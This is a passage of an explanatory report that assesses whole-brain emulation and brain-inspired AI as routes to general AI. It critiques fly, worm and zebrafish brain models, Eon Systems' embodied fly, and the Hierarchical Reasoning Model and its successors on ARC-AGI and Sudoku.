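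A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale". According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* (2026), the scale relates a model's achievable fidelity to the resolution and completeness of the measurements behind it, and to whether researchers can keep updating them. The number of neurons does not determine a model's rank, so a worm model with 302 neurons and every synapse mapped could rank above a human model that uses only brain scans.

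The review is about digital twins, models that stay connected to one living person, so only part of the scale applies to general AI. A medical twin must be updated as its owner's brain ages, but a route to general AI needs only one good copy of one brain, which could come from somebody who has died. Resolution and completeness still apply in full. For living people, Zhang and colleagues recommend combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types, and whole-brain scans. This is sensible for medicine, but most of the wiring in the resulting model would be inferred from statistics, and nobody knows whether such wiring can support thought.

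### The requirement without a price

Even a perfect scan of a brain cannot be used to emulate it without the rules by which its neurons compute and change. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls learning these rules "functionalization" and separates it from scanning, which reads out the state of a particular brain.

An electron microscope shows a synapse's position, size and shape, and gives some indication of whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. It does not show which receptors the receiving side has or how many ion channels of each type lie nearby, both of which help determine how strongly the synapse acts. One model of the fly brain assumes that connection strength is proportional to the number of synapses between two neurons, with a single constant for the whole brain, tuned to one feeding response. Nobody knows how well such a shortcut would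 work in a mammal.

Some signals do not follow the wiring. Neuropeptides are small proteins that spread between cells and can alter a circuit's behaviour for minutes or longer. Chemists have identified 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides, but researchers have reliable sensors for only 12 to 15 neuropeptides and other modulators combined. A few extra variables may be enough to model these substances if their effects are slow and broad, but if most of them matter in detail, modellers need measurements that hardly anyone can make today.

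Uncertainty about which details matter also makes the other requirements uncertain. If modellers need the positions of 20 proteins at every synapse, and each protein requires its own full-resolution image, storage for a human brain rises from 2 zettabytes to 40. Schons warns that hundreds of molecular labels could be needed, which would mean 400 zettabytes or more. If the relevant details include voltages along each branch of a neuron, the computer moves from level 4 to level 5 and must be 10,000 times faster. Schons estimates that a first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, with an error of perhaps tenfold, provided that emulation first succeeds in a small animal. That total is below the $100 billion the same essay gives for a human connectome at current equipment prices, so it already depends on mapping becoming several times cheaper.

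Researchers can at least estimate the cost of the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest recording neurons' electrical activity, then expanding the same tissue and labelling its receptors, to find the smallest set of labels that predicts how a synapse behaves. Schons expects each study in such a series to cost tens of millions of dollars, and a full programme on a fly or a larval fish to cost about $100 million. *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), from the Allen Institute, where one of the report's co-authors works, agrees that more computing power would not remove the need to infer what neurons do from their connections and molecules.

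A further question is how good the rules must be. Linssen and Koene, who describe emulation as a trade-off between performance and the costs of data and operation, propose measuring fidelity by testing a wide repertoire of skills. This suits general AI well, because a detail would matter only if leaving it out made the system less able. But nobody can run such tests on a human emulation until somebody has paid to build one, so the first evidence has to come from animals whose whole brains researchers can already map.

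## Judging a demonstration of an emulated brain

To judge a claim that somebody has copied an animal's brain into a computer, an assessor needs to know what the builders took from the animal, what they fitted or added by hand, what the model then predicted, and how often those predictions were right. A video of a simulated animal moving does not show any of these things.

### Worms with simulated bodies

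The builders of worm models start from the wiring map of *C. elegans* and add nearly everything else. In *Dynamic Worm*, Kim and Shlizerman (2018) connected a simulated nervous system to a simulated body. According to a later account of the model, also titled *Dynamic Worm* (Shlizerman and Kim, 2019), the wiring of 279 neurons came from the animal, and the modellers added equations for the neurons' activity, a layer that turns this activity into muscle forces, and another that turns the forces into postures.

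When the modellers injected current into chosen neurons of the simulated worm, its body crawled forwards, crawled backwards or turned, much as real worms do. Only precise combinations of neurons produced coherent movement, and the modellers had to find them. The open-source project OpenWorm has also joined a neuron model to a body that moves through fluid or gel, according to its 2018 overview, *OpenWorm*. These models show that worm-like wiring can drive worm-like movement, but they are weak evidence of a faithful copy, because a body can move correctly even if most of its neurons behave wrongly.

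### Forecasting a fish's brain activity

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can record almost the whole brain at once. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, recorded 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old fish for about two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual display. They then set a forecasting task. Given about four seconds or four minutes of recorded activity, a model must predict every neuron's activity over the next 30 seconds. Its score at each moment is

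error = average over all neurons of |predicted activity − recorded activity|.

The researchers compared several models with two forecasts that need no training. One repeats each neuron's recent average activity, and the other repeats that neuron's average response to the same part of the same display. The trained models mostly did better than both. But when they were given only four seconds of activity, just 53 of 120 runs beat the display average at the end of the 30 seconds.

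Given four minutes of activity, a simple model that handles each neuron separately did about as well at forecasting as the more elaborate ones. No neuron in that model can affect any other, so it cannot be a copy of a brain. A good score on this task is therefore poor evidence of emulation.

None of the models used the fish's wiring. Lueckmann and colleagues have scanned the same fish with an electron microscope and are still tracing its neurons. When the tracing is finished, modellers will be able to test whether a vertebrate's own wiring improves forecasts of its activity. But they won't know how close a forecast is to the best possible, because brain activity is partly random and nobody has measured how much of it is predictable.

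### A model of the fly's brain

The best results from wiring so far come from the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of more than 125,000 neurons. The simulation used the wiring of an adult fly, and software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to infer whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours.

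Every neuron in the model follows the same rule. A neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts and drifts back there after a disturbance. Each arriving spike pushes the voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between the two neurons. The neuron fires and resets when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. Shiu and colleagues took the numbers in this rule from earlier work, except for the strength of a single synapse, which they fitted.

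The researchers get a prediction by switching on some sensory neurons and seeing which other neurons fire. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts to feed, fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in 1 run out of 100. The response therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring, though a stricter comparison would also refit the synapse strength for each shuffled brain.

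Some of the predictions were new. One little-understood class of taste neurons seemed to attract flies to salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding on weak sugar without stopping it on strong sugar. The same happened when the team activated them in living flies. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch neurons make 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell. The model correctly predicted that only the group with 103 would excite the cell strongly, a much larger difference than the synapse counts suggest.

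The team could test 164 predictions, and 91 percent were correct. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types that tested whether activating a type makes the fly extend its mouthparts.

| | Flies extended mouthparts | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 types, or 95 percent. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 92, or 87 percent. Without the screen, the model's accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84 percent.

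The errors have plausible causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself changes nothing. In living flies, activating one apparently inhibitory cell type does trigger feeding, perhaps because it suppresses another inhibitory neuron. The model also made a wrong prediction about a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

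### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), by the company's chief executive, calls the fly "a real uploaded animal" with 91 percent behaviour accuracy.

The company described the mechanism two days later, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers had joined the brain model of Shiu, who now works there, to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

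1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model computes the activity that follows.
3. The program reads a few output neurons, mostly descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and converts their activity into simple instructions.
4. Ready-made controllers turn the instructions into joint movements, which change what the fly senses next.

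| Behaviour | What the brain model supplies | What produces the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in a neuron linked to forward speed | A controller trained to imitate walking flies |
| Turning | Activity in two types of steering neuron | The same walking controller |
| Grooming | Activity in antennal descending neurons, set off by virtual dust | A grooming controller |
| Feeding | Activity in MN9, set off by sugar | The body model's feeding movement |

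The wiring helps choose the behaviour, but it does not coordinate the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, coordinate them. The critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the model has none of these neurons. It argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the brain, making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

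Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each output affects the body, and they use only a few of a fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. They feed in activity from a separate model of the visual system, but describe it as "decorative" because it hardly influences behaviour. The emulation largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning. Andregg acknowledged that its synapses do not change with experience, so the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories.

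The accuracy figures do not describe the virtual fly either. Shiu and colleagues got the same 91 percent in 2024 when they tested the brain model without a body. *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, published by Human Progress and carrying Eon's announcement, gives 95 percent and attributes it to that earlier model. The 95 percent figure matches the result from the screen of 106 cell types. Nobody has published a comparable score for the fly in the video.

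Eon's brain model meets most of Zanichelli and colleagues' conditions for a minimal brain emulation, though arguably not the one on distinguishing cell types, because every neuron obeys the same rule. But those conditions don't require accurate behaviour or learning, both of which the word "uploaded" implies. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, had told the company not to use the word without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Shiu conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly is not a full copy, and suggested "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

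In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington responded by attaching a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. They kept the worm's connections fixed and trained an artificial network to translate between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for doing what its designers want. The combination walked like a fly. A worm has no legs, so the trained network must have supplied most of the skill.

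How far this undermines Eon's fly depends on how the company connected the brain model to the body. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, and quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga's view that any random network connected that way might produce walking. Eon says that engineers set the links by hand and that only the body's controllers were trained. If so, a fly with scrambled wiring would probably still walk well but rarely start feeding when it tasted sugar, given what happened when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the wiring in their model. Eon could test this by running the same body with shuffled brains and counting the correct responses, but its account includes no such comparison.

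Better maps could replace some of the ready-made control. In 2025, researchers released a map of a male fly's complete central nervous system, including the brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. It shows only the wiring, so making predictions from it requires building a model. Another map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the central nervous system connects to the rest of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes distributed local circuits that together coordinate behaviour. If control is distributed this way, a model without the nerve cord is missing part of what produces the fly's behaviour.

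### Why many models fit the same activity

Suppose that a neuron receives signals from two cells, A and B, which always fire together, and that each joint signal raises its voltage by 10 units. The recording fixes only the sum of the two connection strengths:

strength of A + strength of B = 10.

Strengths of 5 for A and 5 for B fit the recordings perfectly, but so do 9 and 1, or 14 and −4, where B is inhibitory. More recording under the same conditions will not show which pair is right. If an experimenter silences B, the three models predict 5, 9 and 14, so one measurement rules out at least two of them.

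Real circuits have the same ambiguity on a larger scale. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit from the crustacean stomach, and several hundred thousand produced a realistic rhythm. A wiring map rules out connections that don't exist, but it leaves open the strengths of the remaining ones and the properties of each cell. This is why Shiu and colleagues write that connectivity constrains a circuit's mechanism but does not dictate it.

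### Checks on a claimed emulation

Testing a model on activity that its builders did not use for fitting is the least demanding check. It catches a model that has only memorised its data, but the new activity may closely resemble the old. ZAPBench therefore withholds one of its nine displays entirely from training. One model that relied on information about the display did badly on the withheld one, because its training data included no display of that kind.

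Perturbation is a harder test to pass. Experimenters switch a neuron on or off in both the animal and the model, then compare the results. Shiu and colleagues did this with the circuit for drinking water. They silenced six neurons that the model predicted were necessary, and in five cases the flies responded to water less often. They also silenced five neurons predicted to be unnecessary, four of which had no effect. But experiments in worms found that anatomical wiring alone poorly predicts how activity spreads between neurons, probably because some signals travel outside synapses.

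A comparison with shuffled or random wiring tests whether the biological data contribute anything. Brunton's team expected a random network to work as well as the worm's wiring but did not test one, and a reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked for that test. Another reviewer pointed out that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so their wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. Without testing a random network, nobody can tell whether it did. Builders of an embodied model should also try replacing the brain with a simple script.

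Builders should then test behaviour outside the conditions they used to fit the model. A hungry fly and a well-fed one respond differently to the same drop of sugar, and an emulated fly should too. Eon's virtual fly would fail this test because it has no internal state to represent hunger.

Learning is the check that matters most for general AI. Living flies that repeatedly receive an electric shock while smelling an odour learn to avoid that odour. An emulation should learn the same association after about as many trials, keep it for about as long, and lose it if experimenters disable the neurons that flies need for it. Neither Shiu's model nor Eon's can be given this test.

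### What standard analyses can miss

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscientists' methods on a system people already understand. They simulated the 6502, an early home computer chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games. They could record every transistor without noise, which nobody can do with neurons.

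Jonas and Kording then removed each transistor in turn. Nearly half of the removals stopped all three games, nearly half made no difference, and some stopped only one or two games. A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs performs some simple operation that the other games happen not to depend on, though a researcher might mistake it for a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and for patterns shared across many transistors. They found plenty of structure but could not tell from it how the chip processes information.

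This limits what a match between a model and a brain can show. Both may contain cells that respond to the same image, or lose a behaviour when the same region is damaged, and still work differently inside. The study is also mildly encouraging for emulation. The simulated chip ran its games correctly because the simulation had a complete wiring diagram and accurate rules for the transistors, so nobody had to work out the chip's design from its activity. Brain modellers are getting closer to a complete wiring diagram but lack accurate rules for how the brain's components behave.

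### Predicting a brain without explaining it

Builders of a newer kind of model train a large neural network on recordings of brain activity instead of modelling the brain's wiring. The method resembles training a language model on text, and they hope that more data will keep improving the results. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, published by Meta in March 2026, describes one such model, trained on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people. The model predicts brain responses to films, sounds and language, including for people and tasks outside its training data.

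Neuroscientists disagree about whether such predictions will help explain the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated the question in November, and that teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on the approach. Ellie Pavlick objects in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box". The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises the possibility that a network with so many parameters will never yield anything as compact as Newton's laws.

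These objections matter more for brain-inspired AI than for emulation, which does not depend on an explanation. But an emulation's predictions can be right for the wrong reasons. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models of the visual system that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Their performance differed when researchers used them to design images that should make neurons fire at chosen levels, and showed the images to monkeys. Controlling a neuron's activity is a stricter test than predicting it, for much the same reason that silencing cell B was informative. Brain scans also average over very large numbers of neurons, so even a perfect model of the scans would leave most of a brain's internal workings undetermined.

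### From a fly to a human

A fly emulation that passed all these checks, including learning, would be the best evidence yet that the route can work. The requirement to infer cell behavior from structure would then be rated "demonstrated only at small scale" instead of "extrapolated".

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and the two differ in more than size. Many fly neurons are so alike from one fly to the next that researchers can find the same cell in hundreds of animals, test it, and combine the results. Neurons in the human cortex can't be matched one-to-one between people, so modellers would have to rely on rules for whole types of cell. Human neurons also have larger and more complicated dendrites, so a point-neuron model that was good enough for the fly might fail for a human. Intermediate tests in a mouse would be needed to find out.

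A human emulation would be harder to check than a fly emulation. Researchers can breed flies in which light switches a chosen type of neuron on or off, but they cannot do this throughout a human brain. So they would have to judge a human emulation mostly by its behavior, in particular whether it could learn an unfamiliar skill and recall events the original person had never written down or described to anyone.

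If models of the fly brain kept failing despite complete wiring and molecular data, there would be little reason to expect models of the human brain to succeed, because researchers can make far fewer measurements in a human brain.

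## Brain-inspired AI: finding out what the borrowed idea adds

Builders of brain-inspired AI need a principle that helps make brains generally intelligent, and evidence that a machine gains something from it. An assessor therefore has to judge how likely it is that a usable principle exists and whether a particular proposal contains one.

### Why the brain's learning method may be worth finding

People learn from far less data than language models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares open models, including one trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), about 360,000 times as many. The comparison with children is not quite fair, because they also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, start with abilities that evolved, and end up knowing far fewer facts. But even if these differences accounted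 for a factor of 1,000, a gap of several hundredfold would remain.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the explanation lies in how the brain divides its work. In Byrnes's account, most of the brain, including the cortex and the cerebellum, is a learning system that starts with almost no built-in content and applies a fairly uniform method to whatever signals reach it. One piece of evidence for this uniformity is that the "visual" cortex of people blind from birth responds to touch when they read Braille. A much smaller steering system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely prebuilt and supplies the pains, pleasures and urges that determine what the learning system learns to pursue. If Byrnes is right, engineers need the learning method and a suitable set of rewards, but not a catalogue of the circuits in an adult brain.

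In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes works out what would follow if the brain used a learning algorithm that is very different from deep learning, simple enough for people to understand, and still undiscovered. Byrnes does not fully believe these assumptions and offers no evidence for them there. If they hold, running the algorithm directly should take much less computation than simulating the neurons that carry it out. Suppose 30 neurons are wired in a ring so that a wave of activity keeps circling. A brain simulation would model all 30 neurons and their connections, but a programmer who knew what the neurons were for could replace them with one line, y = sin(ωt + φ).

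Byrnes also thinks that once somebody understood the algorithm, developing it to industrial scale could plausibly take less than ten years, and training a transformative system with it could plausibly cost less than $10 million. "Plausibly" here means a probability above roughly 25 percent. Deep learning took about seven years to go from its 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to a language model with over a billion parameters (adjustable weights) in 2019, and developers of a new method would start with much of the hardware, money and expertise already in place. None of this helps estimate how long discovering the algorithm would take.

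Another argument for a compact learning method starts from the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes.

Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes, more than 130,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome therefore cannot list the strength of every connection. It must contain rules for growing a brain, and most of the detail has to come from experience.

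This limits how much can be innate, but 750 megabytes could still hold a great many specialised rules. A short description can also be very hard to find. For example, nobody can find a 32-byte encryption key by trying all the possibilities. The argument is better evidence that the brain relies heavily on learning than that researchers will soon work out how it learns.

Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research, the organisation behind E11 Bio, made a version of the case in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He builds on Byrnes's division and thinks AI researchers have paid too little attention to what the brain is trained to do. A language model mostly learns to predict the next token, whereas evolution may have given the brain many specific objectives, some active only at certain ages, and each could be compact enough to fit in the genome. He points out that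 surveys of brain cells have found especially varied cell types in the steering regions, as one would expect if evolution had put much of its custom design there.

If so, the missing principle might be a set of objectives that researchers could combine with existing networks. They would then need to study the hypothalamus and brainstem as closely as the cortex.

### Two objections to the search

Even if the brain contains a usable principle, researchers may not recognise it. Neurons spike, dendrites compute, glia respond to activity, and whole regions oscillate together. Some of these features may be essential to intelligence, while others may exist because brains have to grow from a single cell, run on 20 watts and work with slow, noisy parts. Jonas and Kording's study of the 6502 chip suggests how hard it is to tell them apart, since even complete recordings did not reveal how the chip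 worked.

Engineers may also build general AI by another route first. Byrnes sets this possibility aside by assuming that unrelated research has not already produced transformative AI. That assumption looks more doubtful in 2026 than it did in 2021, given how far ahead scaled networks are. Engineers could also discover the brain's principle by trial and error, without help from neuroscience.

Neither objection rules out the brain-inspired route, but both make it more important to test individual proposals, because a general argument for borrowing from the brain doesn't support any particular borrowed idea.

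### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and Sapient Intelligence, a laboratory in Singapore, published a network whose design they said came from the brain. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that the network, HRM, scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters. Most accounts give the score as 41 percent. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5 percent.

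ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. The designers wanted each one to need a new idea, so that memorising old answers would not help.

HRM has two modules, and each stores its working state as a list of numbers. The fast module is supposed to handle details, and the slow one to plan. In the published experiments the model works through a puzzle as follows:

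1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state.
2. The slow module updates its own state once, using the result.
3. The two modules repeat steps 1 and 2, and the program reads an answer from the slow module.
4. An outer loop sends both states back to the start for another attempt, up to 16 times. During training, a learned signal can stop the loop early.

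Each attempt consists of six updates by four-layer networks, so 16 attempts are equivalent to a network 384 layers deep. During training, the program compares its answer with the correct one after every attempt and adjusts the weights.

Wang and colleagues compare the speeds of HRM's slow and fast modules to the brain's slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) and fast gamma waves (30 to 100), though they say the modules do not correspond directly to these rhythms. Ordinary looping networks tend to settle into a fixed state too early and stop making progress. HRM's slow module is meant to prevent this by changing the fast module's task each time that module settles.

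### ARC Prize's tests

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles not available online, then removed or replaced parts of the system to see which mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 percent on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2 percent on 120 from the harder ARC-AGI-2. With only 100 puzzles, chance alone gives the first score a standard error of nearly 5 points. A model that had only memorised the public puzzles would probably have scored 10 percent or less, so the original result was largely real.

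The explanation for HRM's score was less sound. The testers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had the same number of parameters and they did not tune it, yet it scored within about 5 points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may account for some of the remaining gap. The two designs did equally well when the model made only one attempt.

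The outer loop mattered much more. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one attempt to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 attempts scored over 15 points higher on its first attempt than a model trained with only one.

ARC Prize also examined what HRM had learned. Its developers had trained it on 960 puzzles, including the example pairs from the 400 puzzles they would test it on. This was within the rules because they held back the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it only on the example pairs from those 400 puzzles, it still reached 31 percent, so about three-quarters of its original score did not depend on practice with other puzzles.

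When the model answers a puzzle, it receives the new grid and an identification number, but not the puzzle's examples. It must have learned during training which rule belongs to that number, so it cannot attempt an unfamiliar puzzle without more training, whereas a person can try one on sight. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that giving the model the examples had worked well on larger sets of similar puzzles, but that identification numbers worked much better with so little data.

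The evidence suggests that the two-speed hierarchy, the feature that made HRM seem brain-like, contributed little to its result. Wang and colleagues also gave biological reasons for the outer loop, citing feedback connections in the cortex and rhythms that control when the brain learns. But the earlier Universal Transformer already had a similar loop and a way of deciding when to stop. If biology can justify any part of a system after the fact, the system's success is poor evidence for borrowing from the brain.

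### A smaller model without the biology

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) kept HRM's looping and dropped its neuroscience. Its Tiny Recursive Model has a single two-layer network and 7 million parameters. The model stores a proposed answer and separate working notes, revises the notes several times, then uses them to improve the answer. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40 and 5 percent on the same public puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) awarded the paper first place among the papers in that year's competition. The best verified system in the same review, built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and the leading general-purpose models have since scored far higher.

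Jolicoeur-Martineau also ran many of the ablations missing from the HRM paper, using a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. The table combines those results with later ones from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026), whose design is called STRM.

| System | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| TRM with HRM's shortened training rule | 56.5% |
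| TRM with one state instead of two | 71.9% |
| STRM, one state that changes at many speeds | 91.2% |
| STRM with the same speed throughout | 81.9% |
| STRM with no averaging over time | 55.0% |

HRM's shortened training rule reduced its accuracy the most. The rule calculates weight changes from only the last update of each module, which Wang and colleagues defended partly because the brain probably cannot replay a long history of its own activity. When Jolicoeur-Martineau traced the calculation back through a full cycle of updates instead, accuracy rose by 31 points, even though that method is less biologically plausible.

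Results for the two states are harder to interpret. TRM did much worse with only one, which seemed to show that it needed both. But Glass and colleagues then built a single-state model that beat TRM with the same number of parameters and the same computation. Each number in its state is a running average:

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × latest output.

When a is 1, the number holds only the latest output, and when a is 1/49, it changes slowly and retains traces of dozens of earlier outputs. The program reads its answer only from the slower half of the numbers, so the faster half holds intermediate results, even though the program has no second module for them.

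Averaging at a single speed accounts for about 27 points of the gain, and spreading the speeds adds another 9. The additional 9 points are the best support in these experiments for the idea that a mind benefits from working at several timescales. They do not support the two-module hierarchy, and engineers had been building recurrent networks with several timescales for years. The result also shows that a drop in performance after an ablation does not prove the removed part necessary, because a better substitute may exist.

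Several other groups have reached similar conclusions about the hierarchy. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and doubled the depth of the fast one. The altered model did as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares HRM with four transformer baselines, and Glass and colleagues cite it as finding that looping transformers with one state are comparable to HRM. According to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), HRM tends to stop at the first stable state it reaches, even when that state represents a wrong answer. If so, the slow module, which was included partly to prevent early settling, does not reliably prevent it.

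TRM has some of HRM's other limits. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a trained copy the wrong identification numbers, and its score fell from 40 percent to zero. TRM's developers had it answer 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and take a vote. Without the vote, it scored 29 percent. Its accuracy was already 38.25 percent after one step of recursion, close to its final 40.5 percent. On Sudoku, however, STRM's accuracy rose from 91 to 97 percent when Glass and colleagues let it run four times as long at test time.

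### The hierarchy in language models

The closest HRM's developers have come to a reply is HRM-Text, a language model version of HRM with a billion parameters. Guan Wang, who led the original work, and a partly different team trained it for about $1,500 on questions paired with answers instead of ordinary text. The team then ran the kind of experiment that the first paper lacked, adding one change at a time to a plain transformer while holding training computation fixed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and MATH consists of competition math problems.

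| Model | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that learns to predict questions and answers | 40.6% | 35.4% |
| Same, but it learns to predict only the answers | 47.7% | 47.0% |
| Same, and it can also read each question in both directions | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| Same training, with the HRM design | 60.7% | 56.2% |

The HRM design added about 8 points on each test. On MMLU, the other two changes, neither of which involves hierarchy, added nearly 13. HRM's advantage on MMLU falls to 4 points compared with a larger ordinary transformer, which used about the same training computation and scored 56.7 percent.

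Even so, this is better evidence for HRM than the original puzzles provided. The team also tried TRM as a language model. Its training became unstable at a billion parameters, though the team had reduced the number of loops in TRM to keep the computation equal. Separate fast and slow modules may help with language even if they do not help with Sudoku. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), a controlled comparison across six domains, also reports that the benefit of an explicit hierarchy depends on the domain.

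The headline claim for HRM-Text is that it competes with models that used 96 to 432 times as much computation. This is weaker evidence for the architecture because those models learned mostly from ordinary text, so the comparison mixes the effect of the hierarchy with that of the training data. Part of HRM-Text's data also came from larger models, and the total excludes the computation used to train those larger models.

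*Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) compared language models that reuse the same layers and found a much larger benefit from two speeds. A model that repeated a single block at a uniform rate had an average error of about 7.6 nats per token, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2,000 equally likely options. A two-speed version reached 4.18 nats, equivalent to about 65 options. The 7.6 figure is so high that it suggests the uniform model had barely learned anything, so the gap may reflect the difficulty of training that model more than the value of hierarchy. In a separate comparison with identical settings, the two-speed model did slightly worse than an ordinary four-layer transformer.

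### Four checks on a borrowed idea

**Matched computation.** Two models with the same number of parameters can use very different amounts of computation if one uses its parameters repeatedly. ARC Prize compared HRM with a transformer of the same size but didn't match their computation, so the near-tie understates how well an ordinary design can do. A fair comparison gives both models the same computation or shows the results for a range of amounts.

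**A tuned baseline.** Developers usually spend more effort on their own design than on the baseline they hope to beat. Glass and colleagues found that TRM's program for creating extra practice mazes gave some mazes inconsistent answers. After they fixed this and adjusted the training, TRM solved 94.5 percent of the mazes instead of the published 85.3, and their own model solved 94.2. If they had compared their model with the published figure, they would have reported a false gain of about 9 points.

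**Hidden tests.** Someone other than the developers should score the system on problems that nobody could have used to design it. Leakage is harder to spot when developers save many versions of a model during training and report whichever does best on the test. In one set of Sudoku runs, the best saved versions of TRM averaged 88 percent, while the final versions averaged 77 percent.

**Survival at scale.** A mechanism may help a small model by supplying something that a larger one learns for itself. The scaling law introduced earlier, error = floor + a / Cᵇ, shows how a lead can disappear. Suppose that a brain-inspired design starts with 10 percent less error above the floor, but has an exponent b of 0.04 where the ordinary design has 0.05. The two will be equal when computation has grown by a factor k for which

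0.9 × k⁰·⁰¹ = 1,

which makes k about 38,000. HRM-Text used about 10²¹ FLOP, so a lead of that kind would be gone by 4 × 10²⁵, a size that the largest language models have already passed. The numbers are invented, but nobody can rule out such a pattern by testing one small model. HRM-Text's developers trained ordinary transformers with up to 3 billion parameters but took the HRM design no further than 1 billion, and they leave larger models to future work. To find out whether the lead lasts, they would need to train both designs at several sizes and compare the slopes.

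### Spikes, predictive coding and low-power chips

Units in most artificial neural networks output a number at every step. Units in a spiking network send brief pulses and otherwise stay silent, as neurons do. This makes training harder, because a unit that either fires or doesn't gives gradient descent no smooth slope to follow. Developers get around this by using a smooth approximation of firing during training, or by training a conventional network and converting it into a spiking one.

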